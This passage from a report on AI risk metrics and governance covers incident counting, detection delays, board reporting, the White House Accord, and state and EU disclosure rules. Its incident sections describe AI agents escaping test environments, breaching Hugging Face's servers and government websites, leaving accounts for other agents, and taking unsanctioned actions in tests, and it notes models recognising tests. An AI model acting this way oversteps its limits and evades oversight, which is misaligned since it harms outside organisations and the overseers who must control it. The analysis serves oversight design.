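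A severity scale also leaves out the cause of an event. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler suggests reading the disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI as three distinct failure modes, each with its own remedy, rather than as a series of rising severity. Two events with the same severity rating may need different fixes, so each entry needs to record the cause as well as the rating.

Incident counts depend on what a report treats as one event. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the July breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). A report could list the same break-in as one incident, 41 servers or 17,000 events. In Australia, Stanciuc's *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026) counted four agencies in late September. A few days later, the Guardian's figure, relayed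 in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), was six government websites.

Reports should also count failed attempts separately from successes. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Medicare agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. One research task therefore produced an event on rung 3 and another on rung 2. The simplest rule is to count one incident per common cause and list beside it every organisation affected and every failed attempt.

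### Time to detect, notify and contain

The Medicare agent got in at about 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June, Canberra time. OpenAI emailed the agency responsible on 10 September, 83 days later by Australian dates. Some accounts give the first date as 18 June, the date in California at the time. Counting from 18 June gives 84 days, but this mixes a Californian date with an Australian one.

Those 83 days contain two delays. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, so it took at most 54 days to detect it and at least 29 more to notify the agency. Better monitoring would shorten the first delay, while the second depends on procedure, such as deciding in advance who contacts the victim.

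OpenAI's notification email went to an inbox for public tips, where the agency's staff first saw it about 35 hours later. Documents tabled in the Australian parliament show that the prime minister's office learned of the intrusion nine days after the email was sent. The agency's systems had never detected it.

OpenAI's later discovery in New South Wales shows why detection and notification delays need separate figures. Its agents had accessed a state government website in June. OpenAI found this on 29 September and told the state after a 48-hour review. Detection took at least 91 days, longer than in the Medicare case, but notification took about two days instead of 29. A report that gave only the total delay would show OpenAI getting slower and omit the large improvement in notification time.

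Hugging Face detected the breach of its systems before OpenAI did. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI's agents began running code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and that Hugging Face had caught and disclosed the attack by 16 July. An alert at OpenAI led to an investigation on 19 July. OpenAI connected its agents to the breach the next day and disclosed this on 21 July. By these dates, OpenAI took eight days to detect the incident and two more to disclose its role.

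But OpenAI had seen parts of the problem as early as late May, when an internal team observed an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, two weeks before the agents ran any code at Hugging Face, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop. Measuring detection alone would show only that OpenAI noticed the problem, so a report also needs the time to contain, which runs from the first alert until the activity stops. OpenAI removed some of the agents' access in early July but began stopping the test runs only on 19 July, 22 days after the alert. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of its own alert, but its agents had already been active for up to three days.

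OpenAI has since told staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The share of these alerts that staff handle within this limit would make a good key control indicator.

Averages of these times include only incidents that have been found, so searching for old incidents can make a company look worse. Suppose Kestrel's developer takes one day to detect each of nine incidents, then searches old records and finds a tenth that is 120 days old. The average time to detect rises from 1 day to about 13, while the median stays at 1 day and does not reflect the old case. A board would learn more from the median together with the longest delay and the number of incidents found only by searching old records.

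### Rates and their denominators

A count of incidents or near misses means little without the number of opportunities for something to go wrong. AISI published both figures for its July test. It ran a simulated network attack 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions | Actions per 100 runs |
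|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 | 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 | 6 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 | 16 |

Two of the seven models (29%) misbehaved, and misbehavior occurred in 8% of runs. If each run consisted of 500 steps, the 19 unsanctioned actions would make up 0.03% of 61,000 steps. All of these figures are correct, and someone could choose among them to alarm or reassure readers. Dividing by steps makes any agent look safe, because most of an agent's steps are harmless even in a run where it attacks someone.

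The overall 8% also depends on how often AISI used each model. If it had run only Mythos 5, the figure would have been about 21%. For a decision about one model, the relevant rate is the share of that model's runs that had an incident. The count of actions is a poorer guide because one persistent agent can inflate it. Most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained line of activity.

Even the comparison between models is weaker than it looks, because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions in public, and later agents found and used them. A standard test that assumes independence puts the chance of a gap this wide at about 2% if Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally likely to misbehave. The same assumption would give an upper limit of about 7% on the rate of unsanctioned actions for the five models that had none in 44 runs between them.

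AISI also warned that it could not say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. It had left internet access open and switched off the developers' cyber filters, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. Test conditions can greatly change how often models misbehave. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during a cybersecurity test could fall more than a hundredfold when it added the instructions and harness of its public ChatGPT product. A rate from a permissive test therefore does not predict the rate among customers, and a low rate among customers is poor evidence about a company's internal tests, where the Hugging Face breach began.

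For a model in use, a report might give the incident rate per hour of agent activity. Suppose Kestrel causes 4 incidents in 200,000 agent-hours in one quarter and 6 in 600,000 in the next. The rate has halved, from 2 to 1 per 100,000 hours, but the number of incidents has risen by 50%. The board needs both figures, because management can fairly claim that each hour is safer even though the public suffers more incidents.

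### More reports or more danger

A rise in reported incidents may only mean that a company is looking harder. OpenAI, for example, has been working back month by month through 50 petabytes of records of its agents' past activity, in a review that costs more than $500,000 a day. By early October it had notified more than 100 organisations and expected to notify more, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe*. OpenAI also notifies organisations when it is unclear whether the information was meant to be public, so the number of notifications is not a count of breaches. Because the review covers past activity, a rise in notifications in October is also weak evidence of what the agents did that month.

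The simplest correction is to plot incidents by the date they happened, not the date someone found them. The New South Wales case then adds to June's total. Recent months will always look better than they should because people are still looking for incidents from them, so a chart can mark those months as incomplete.

A developer can also measure its detection directly by staging harmless incidents and counting how many its monitors catch. Suppose Kestrel's monitors catch 30% of staged incidents in spring and 80% in autumn, while the real incidents they catch rise from 12 to 24. The estimated true numbers are

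12 / 0.30 = 40 and 24 / 0.80 = 30

so reports have doubled while incidents have fallen by a quarter. The estimate is only as good as the staging, since real incidents may be harder to spot than the ones that staff invent.

Another method is to run the same monitor over old and new records. OpenAI did something like this after the Hugging Face breach, when it improved its chain-of-thought monitor and applied it to a training run that had helped produce the main model involved. Probing of the surrounding systems and unauthorised messages between agents both became more common as the run went on. Better detection cannot easily explain that rise, because the same monitor covered the whole run. But OpenAI had tuned the monitor with the incident in mind, so it may have been better at detecting the behaviour seen in the later stages than other kinds of misbehaviour earlier in the run.

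Comparing two separate searches of the same records gives a rough estimate of how many incidents both missed. If the developer's monitor finds 20 incidents, outside reviewers find 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the reviewers caught half of what the monitor caught. If they also caught half of all incidents, the true total is about 30. The two lists together contain 25, which leaves about five that nobody has found. The method assumes the searches are independent. If the reviewers use the same kind of monitor as the developer, both will tend to miss the same incidents, and the estimate will be too low.

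## What executives and boards receive

Directors see tiers, harm estimates and incident counts only if someone in the company has the job of passing them on. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published something about who does this, but outsiders see little of what directors read.

### Reporting lines at three developers

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes its recommendations to the chief executive or his delegate. Under the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the board's Safety and Security Committee can require reports from management, and the board can reverse management's decision. OpenAI has also given the committee authority to delay a release over safety concerns. But the committee learns about problems mainly from the managers whose decisions it reviews, which limits when it can use these powers.

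The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. According to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaign page hostile to OpenAI, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The other two are Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. The Foundation appointed Christiano in September 2026, about six weeks before a deadline it had agreed with California's attorney general for adding a director who isn't on the company's board. The nine who sit on both boards have to weigh the Foundation's charitable mission against their duties to the company's investors.

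The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy required the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive to send the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust their decision, the evidence and any feedback before they went ahead. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and appoint some of its directors. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, report that these directors now hold a majority on the board. They also criticise the Trust for its secrecy, its trustees' one-year terms and the shareholders' power to override it. Both sit on Meta's Oversight Board, so they have an interest in presenting it as a source of lessons.

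Since rewriting its policy in February 2026, Anthropic has based its public reporting on two documents. The Risk Report, planned for every three to six months, covers its models' dangerous capabilities, how they could cause harm, the safeguards in place and the overall level of risk. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for improving security, alignment and other safeguards. Anthropic does not treat these goals as binding, but it has promised to grade its progress publicly. Directors can compare the two documents and ask, for example, why a weakness that appears in two Risk Reports has no goal in the Roadmap.

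Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, so information must pass through more layers to reach the board. Its February 2025 framework made internal management bodies, such as its AGI Safety Council, responsible for approving responses to dangerous capabilities. Alphabet's directors oversee major risks through their Audit and Compliance Committee, but the framework does not specify what the management bodies must tell the directors.

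| Company | Who decides | Who oversees the decision | What is not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chief executive or delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Safety and Security Committee | The committee's papers |
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board, with a majority appointed by the Trust | Board papers, the Trust's governing agreement and redacted parts of Risk Reports |
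| Google DeepMind | Internal councils | Alphabet's board | The councils' papers and what Alphabet's directors receive from them |

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company is to run internal controls that monitor its models for risks, including cyber, biological and chemical ones, during training and deployment, and that stop the models from hacking other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. An independent board committee receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that problems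 get fixed.

The committee therefore hears from both management and the auditor. It also receives reports from the teams that operate the controls, according to the text printed in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A director can compare the three accounts and ask about any differences.

The Accord is voluntary, with no penalties and no supervising agency. However, the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, notes that the Federal Trade Commission might act against a company that breaks a public promise.

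On 3 December the companies met officials and agreed to a timetable, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026 they are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The commitment on boards is weaker because the companies say only that they "will aim to" have their independent committees meet by the same date to review compliance.

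The auditors may therefore start work a month before the companies have minimum standards to audit against. At their first meetings, the committees may have little to review beyond plans and contracts. Directors could use these meetings to agree on what the auditor will test and which findings must come straight to them.

The signatories have not named an auditing standard. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that they have no common auditor or single testing method. A legal commentary on Mondaq adds that the Accord sets no qualifications for auditors, no rules on their independence and no duty to publish their findings. The Accord also does not specify what a committee should do when an auditor finds a serious problem.

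Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors and rules on conflicts of interest. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it would probably benefit from such rules. The Cato Institute likes that companies can choose their auditors without government licensing, but it also asks which agency or document would determine whether a company's controls are "robust". Because critics with such different interests both point to this gap in standards, it is hard to dismiss the concern as a sales pitch.

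Suppose Kestrel's developer hires an auditor to check only that its misuse filter ran every day. The auditor could truthfully report that it ran on all 92 days of the quarter. Directors might take this as good news about safety, even though the filter alone lets about 46% of persistent attackers through.

Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reports that the companies stressed the need for standards on auditing internal controls and will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body. The companies under audit would then have a large say in what counts as passing. Joint standards could also bring legal trouble. Law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

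OpenAI has gone further than naming an auditor. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names four outside organisations that will work with the company's internal systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked this work to the Accord. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, so its role is closer to a consultant's than an auditor's.

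Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee level" access. OpenAI's pilot looks much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that evaluators can ask to speak to more staff.

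Under Apollo's terms, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. These limits may be reasonable for a public report, but a board committee should get the full version, including anything management declined to confirm.

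### Directors' duties in Delaware

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are Delaware corporations. Delaware law requires directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings them information about central risks. Lawyers call this the Caremark duty, after a 1996 case. According to the Delaware Supreme Court in Stone v. Ritter (2006), directors can breach it by completely failing to set up a reporting system or by setting one up and consciously ignoring it. Shareholders who sue have to show bad faith, and most such suits fail.

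In Marchand v. Barnhill (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholders' suit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, proceed past a motion to dismiss. Blue Bell had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had seen positive tests for the bacteria, but the board had no food safety committee, no schedule for discussing food safety and no rule that managers had to report such results. The court reasoned that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

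In 2021 Delaware's Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, and managers sent the board safety information only when they chose to. The case settled for $237.5 million.

The duty plausibly extends to frontier AI. Anthropic and OpenAI depend on their models much as Blue Bell depended on ice cream, and both have published frameworks that describe catastrophic harm their models could cause. Since the breaches of 2026, their directors would also struggle to argue that they had no warning. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers have a related duty to watch for warning signs in their own area and report them upward.

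Good arguments also support a narrower reading. Successful Caremark claims usually involve a company that broke the law, and courts hesitate to punish directors for business risks that turned out badly. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a suit against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product hackers had used to reach its customers. The court accepted that cybersecurity was critical to the company, but the board had assigned the subject to committees. Although the full board had gone about two years without a report on it, the shareholders had not shown that the directors acted in bad faith. A developer that loses control of an agent without breaking any law could rely on that decision. Alphabet could also argue that AI is only one of its businesses, though Boeing's size did not protect its directors.

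New AI safety laws weaken that defence because the same lapse can now be illegal. Lawsuits can also cause the corporate losses that shareholders need before they can claim against directors. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped their test environment, and it names the Foundation and the company but no individual director. The state wants the company to change its practices and give up profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The allegations are unproven, and OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

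Even on a generous reading, Delaware law requires little of boards. A board that has a safety committee and receives regular reports would probably comply, no matter how poor the metrics in those reports are.

### What banks learned about risk reports

During the financial crisis of 2007–2008, many large banks could not quickly add up how much they would lose if a particular trading partner failed. In 2013 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international group of central banks and supervisors, responded with *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting*, usually called BCBS 239. Four of its principles, on accuracy, completeness, timeliness and adaptability, also apply well to AI.

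Accuracy means that someone can trace a reported figure to its source and reconcile it with other records. If a board paper gives Kestrel's success rate as 30%, an auditor should be able to find the 40 test transcripts behind it and count 12 successes.

A complete report covers all material risks across the company. The Hugging Face breach came from an internal test, so a board report limited to released products would have left it out.

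How fast a report must arrive depends on how fast the risk can change. At OpenAI, 22 days passed between the alert of 27 June and the first steps to stop the tests. A board that met on the first day of each quarter would have met once in that time, on 1 July, four days after the alert. Unless someone had told the directors about the alert immediately, they would not have discussed it until October.

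Adaptability is the ability to answer a new question at short notice. After the Hugging Face breach, a director might have asked how many other agents had internet access and how many of those were unmonitored. A company can practise for this by having the committee ask an unannounced question once or twice a year and record how long a reliable answer takes.

The Basel Committee also makes directors responsible for deciding what they want to receive and for telling management when a report falls short. When the committee reviewed 31 of the largest banks in 2023, only two fully complied with all of its principles.

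### A one-page report on Kestrel

The page below covers one quarter, with the previous quarter's figures in brackets. Each percentage in the margin row is a score on the developer's test for the next tier. For cyberattack, that test has 40 hardened targets and is much harder than the break-in exercises that placed Kestrel in High.

| | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattack | Loss of control | Automated AI research |
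|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier | Below High | High | Below High | High |
| Margin to next threshold | 24 points: scored 36% (36%), High at 60% | 20 points: scored 30% (10%), Critical at 50% | 48 points: scored 12% (12%), High at 60% | 40 points: scored 10% (10%), Critical at 50% |
| Safeguard strength | No extra safeguards required | 14% (14%) of persistent attackers get through, limit 21% | Monitors catch 80% (80%) of staged incidents, target 95% | 9 (7) of 10 required security controls in place |
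| Incidents | 0 (0) | 4 (3) | 2 (1) | 0 (0) |
| Overdue fixes | None | 1, by 12 days | 3, the oldest by 41 days | 1, by 20 days |
| Confidence | Moderate: written tests only | Moderate: outside testers agreed, but only 40 targets | Low: Kestrel often recognised the tests | Low: few test projects |
| Decision | None | Fund Critical-tier safeguards by 31 January, or stop training more capable versions | Keep Kestrel off the live internet in internal tests until monitors reach 95% | None |

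No tier has changed, but the cyber score has risen 20 points in a quarter. Another rise of the same size would take it to Critical before the board's next regular meeting. With 12 successes on 40 targets, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 18% to 45%, so the model is probably still below the cut-off. But the safeguards may take months to build, so the directors have to decide on them now.

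The cyber safeguards pass under the current limit, with 14% of attackers getting through against a maximum of 21%. That limit assumes that 3% of attacks on large companies succeed with Kestrel's help, and the safeguards would fail if Kestrel's new skill had raised the rate to 4%. Management therefore has to recalculate the limit whenever the capability score changes, or directors will see an outdated pass.

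A line below the table can give the hours of agent activity in each quarter, so directors see the incident rate as well as the count. The page should also list overdue fixes, because directors can use them to judge management's follow-through without knowing machine learning. For a fix that is 41 days late, the report should name the person responsible and give a new due date.

Every decision should also have a default. In Kestrel's case, management might stop training more capable versions on 1 February unless the board has approved the money. Without a default, the company keeps going whenever the directors postpone a decision.

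### What executives need to see

Executives can stop a training run this afternoon, so they need more detail and need it sooner.

| | Executives | Directors |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Serious alerts at once, everything else weekly | Quarterly, before major releases and at once after a serious incident |
| Models | Every model in training, testing or use | Models near or above a threshold, plus a count of the rest |
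| Test results | Every score, with sample size and conditions | Margin to the next threshold |
| Safeguards | Results by type of attack, monitor downtime and response times | Results against the agreed limits |
| Fixes | All open fixes and who is responsible | Overdue fixes |

Suppose the company has five models and runs six tests on each model in each of the four domains every week. Executives get 120 scores a week, or 1,560 a quarter. The directors' page has 28 cells, so whoever chooses what goes into them has considerable power over what the board knows. The internal team that checks the controls should make that choice, and managers who want to release the model should not be able to edit the team's work.

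The external auditor can check the selection by tracing a random sample of scores back to the test records. If 5% of the scores are wrong, a sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one wrong score, and a sample of 60 has a 95% chance.

Some events should go to the board whether or not anyone judges them important. At both Blue Bell and Boeing, managers knew about problems and the directors did not. A company can list the triggers in advance, such as any unauthorised access to an outside system, any monitor that someone has switched off, or any severe alert that staff have overruled. The last trigger would have sent OpenAI's 27 June alert to its directors. It would also send them many false alarms, so the committee should review the list after a few months and drop triggers that never lead to anything useful.

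### One score or a profile

Some directors will still want a single number, and there is a fair case for one. Directors have limited time, a single score is easy to follow over several years, and a company can tie executives' bonuses to it. Management can also easily hide bad news on a page with 28 cells.

Around 1990 Dennis Weatherstone, the chairman of JPMorgan, had his staff send him a short report at 4:15 each afternoon estimating how much the bank might lose over the next day. This helped to popularise value at risk, a single figure for the loss a portfolio should only rarely exceed. The figure had two advantages that an AI safety score lacks: it measured all the bank's risks in dollars, and staff could compare it with the bank's actual results every day.

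Even so, JPMorgan's value-at-risk figures later proved misleading. In January 2012 one of the bank's offices switched to a new model, which cut the reported figure for its portfolio from $132 million to $66 million. The portfolio went on to lose more than $6 billion. A US Senate subcommittee described the model change in its 2013 report on the portfolio.

Averaging tier labels is meaningless because they are only ranks, but averaging the underlying scores has problems too. Suppose Kestrel's developer calculates how far the model has come towards the next threshold in each domain. The cyber figure is 30/50, or 60%. The other three are 60%, 20% and 20%, so the average is 40%, up from 30% in the previous quarter. If Kestrel reaches Critical for cyber next quarter and nothing else changes, the average will be 50%. The directors would see a score halfway up the scale when the company's own rules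 required its most serious response.

Management could also lower the average without addressing the cyber problem, for instance by replacing the biology test with a harder one. A composite score gives management an incentive to make the easiest improvement, which may be in a domain where nobody was worried.

The profile is better for decisions. To stop management from burying bad news in it, the page can open with a sentence naming the domain closest to its limit and the largest change since the last report. For Kestrel, it would read, "Cyber capability has tripled and could reach Critical next quarter."

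### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. According to Reuters' account of the story, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Kestrel's page would have been a poor guide for OpenAI's directors here, because it has no row for what concerned OpenAI, the model's tendency to take unauthorized actions. The tier row would probably have looked the same as for GPT-6 Astra, which was already at Critical for cybersecurity. The incident row could have been empty if the tests were properly contained, and monitors and filters might have performed as before.

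The page therefore needs one more row, for out-of-scope actions. Suppose Kestrel exceeds its permissions in 5 of 10,000 test tasks, and the developer's limit is 1 in 10,000. If customers would run 2 million tasks a day, the test result implies about 1,000 out-of-scope actions a day, and even the limit would allow 200. Whether 200 is acceptable depends on what those actions are, so the row should also give the worst one seen in testing. To show with 95% confidence that the model is within the limit, the developer would need about 30,000 test tasks with no violations.

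The row should also give the instructions used in the test, because in AISI's exercise a more explicit ban on internet access almost eliminated GPT-6 Astra's attacks on outside projects. If clearer instructions had a similar effect on GPT-6.1, management might propose a limited release with those instructions built in, and directors would then have to ask what happens when a customer changes them.

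The extra row could show the board why a model in the same tiers as its predecessor might need a different decision. For a model like GPT-6.1, the decision cell should list three options (release, restricted release and no release) and the test result that would let management resubmit the proposal.

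## What regulators receive and how they can check it

A board can ask management for any figure, but a regulator usually gets only what the law lists and then has to find a way to check it. Frontier developers face four main sets of rules: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois' SB 315 and the EU's AI Act. Following the EU's code of practice is one way to comply with the AI Act. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

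California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. Most of Illinois' law starts on the same day, but its duties on frameworks and audits start in 2028, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's site. The EU's duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not demand information, get access to models or order recalls to enforce them until 2 August 2026, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

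### The duties compared

The state entries below come from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The EU entries combine the AI Act with the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
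|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | As in California | As in California | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, presumed to include any trained with more than 10²⁵ operations |
| What they file or publish | Safety framework, transparency report, summaries of risk from internal use, incident reports | The same, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | As in New York, plus an audit report | Safety framework, Model Report, incident reports |
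| How often | Framework: yearly review. Transparency report: each new model. Internal-use summary: every three months by default | The same; ownership statement every two years | The same; ownership statement and audit every year | Model Report: by release, then at least every six months for top models, with exceptions |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
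| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| What is public | Framework and transparency report, with redactions | The same, plus a list of large developers | As in New York, plus a summary and redacted copy of the audit | Summaries of the framework and Model Report, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

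The thresholds for coverage differ by a factor of ten, so a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would fall under the EU rules but none of the state laws. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. In a statement printed with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the EU's threshold within a few years and asked the Commission to address this, for instance by raising the threshold.

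The penalties differ even more. If Kestrel's developer earned $10 billion a year, the EU could fine it up to $300 million, while California could fine it $1 million per violation, or 0.01% of its annual revenue. The main penalty clauses in all three state laws apply only to large developers. Smaller developers of frontier models must still report incidents, but these clauses set no fine for failing to do so.

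### What the states receive

In California, a large developer must publish a safety framework covering ten topics, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks of using its models internally. The developer chooses the thresholds itself, but it breaks the law if it doesn't follow its framework. New York's wording is a little stricter, because a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California requires it to describe how it "approaches" each one.

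The developer also publishes a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model, which must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent of third parties' involvement. A system card counts if it includes this information. The law doesn't specify how detailed the summary must be. Kestrel's developer could give every score with its sample size, or write only that Kestrel reached High for cyberattack and has suitable safeguards. Illinois asks for these summaries in a machine-readable format, which will make developers easier to compare if they report the same things.

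Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risk from using their models internally. The public never sees these summaries. They matter because a model can cause harm before any customer has it, as the Hugging Face breach showed. Developers send a summary every three months unless they choose another reasonable schedule and tell the office in writing. In New York, the state has to agree to a different schedule.

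An official can't tell from these summaries what the developer never assessed, because the developer only has to summarise "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. SB 53 also gives the office no express power to demand the test records behind the summaries.

From January 2027, the office must report every year to the legislature and governor with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. New York's first such report is due in 2028 and Illinois' in 2029. Because there are so few large developers, officials may have to leave out many details to hide who was involved. Incident counts are also hard to interpret without a denominator, such as hours of agent activity, which SB 53 doesn't require developers to supply.

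### The EU's Model Report

The EU asks for much more. A company that signs the Code promises to submit a Safety and Security Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. The report goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The table matches some of the report's contents to questions an official might ask.

| Question | What the Model Report must contain |
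|---|---|
| Why is the risk acceptable? | A detailed justification, the safety margin and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail |
| How much depends on the safeguards? | Risk estimates, and a comparison of the risk with safeguards in place and with the model's abilities fully brought out |
| Can we trust the tests? | All relevant results, how the testers elicited and scored them, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation |
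| What did outsiders find? | Available reports from external evaluators and security reviewers |
| What is coming next? | How the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, and how later models may differ |

The conditions for failure are perhaps the most useful entry. Kestrel's developer could write that it accepts the risk to large companies because 14% of persistent attackers get past its safeguards, and that this reason would no longer justify accepting the risk if more than 3.7% of attacks with Kestrel's help succeeded. The AI Office could then ask for the latest estimate of that success rate at any time.

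The random samples let officials look for problems that scores can hide, but five transcripts can easily miss them. If Kestrel cheated in 5% of its test runs, five transcripts would have only a 23% chance of including one of those runs. The AI Office would need 45 transcripts for a 90% chance, and the Code lets it ask for more than five.

Companies send the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. They update it for their most capable models at least every six months, and sooner after certain changes. They can skip a six-monthly update if, for example, the model hasn't changed or a more capable one will follow within a month. Each update includes a log of what changed and why, so officials don't have to compare two long documents.

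The company decides whether the risk is acceptable and can release the model without the AI Office approving its Model Report, though the office can object afterwards. If the office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends a shorter interim version first.

Signing the Code is voluntary, and a developer can comply with the AI Act in other ways. The Code also states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges that the safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice and would improve safety if enough companies adopted it.

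### No regime sets a numerical risk metric

None of these regimes specifies which risk metric developers must use or how much risk is too much. The numbers in the laws mostly determine which companies have duties, how quickly they must report and how much they can be fined. SB 53 does define a catastrophic risk by its severity: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. But it sets no probability, requiring only that the risk be "foreseeable and material".

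The EU comes closest, since signatories to its code of practice must define measurable risk tiers and estimate both the probability and severity of harm. But the estimate can be a probability distribution, a cell in a risk matrix or a single word such as "moderate". The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained no key performance indicators and told readers not to expect any in the final version.

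Kestrel's developer could therefore report a residual risk of $2.8 million a year while a competitor reported "moderate", and both could satisfy this part of the Code. The AI Office could not tell from those two entries which model was more dangerous.

A compulsory dollar figure might be worse than this freedom. SaferAI's human and simulated experts sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten on the same cyber risk, so a required estimate could depend mainly on whom the company asked. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. A regulator could still standardise the evidence without setting a limit on risk, for example by requiring companies to report the sample size, number of attempts, tools and computing budget with every test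 score.

### Coloured bands at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses numbers to decide how closely it supervises a plant. Since 2000, its Reactor Oversight Process has given each plant a colour for each performance indicator, which operators report every quarter. Inspectors' findings also get colours, many of them based on how much the problem raised the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core.

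One indicator counts unplanned emergency shutdowns over the past year, scaled to 7,000 hours of operation. A plant with four such shutdowns in 8,000 hours scores 4 × 7,000 / 8,000 = 3.5, which is rated white.

| Colour | Unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours | Added yearly chance of core damage from a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Up to 3 | Below 1 in 1,000,000 |
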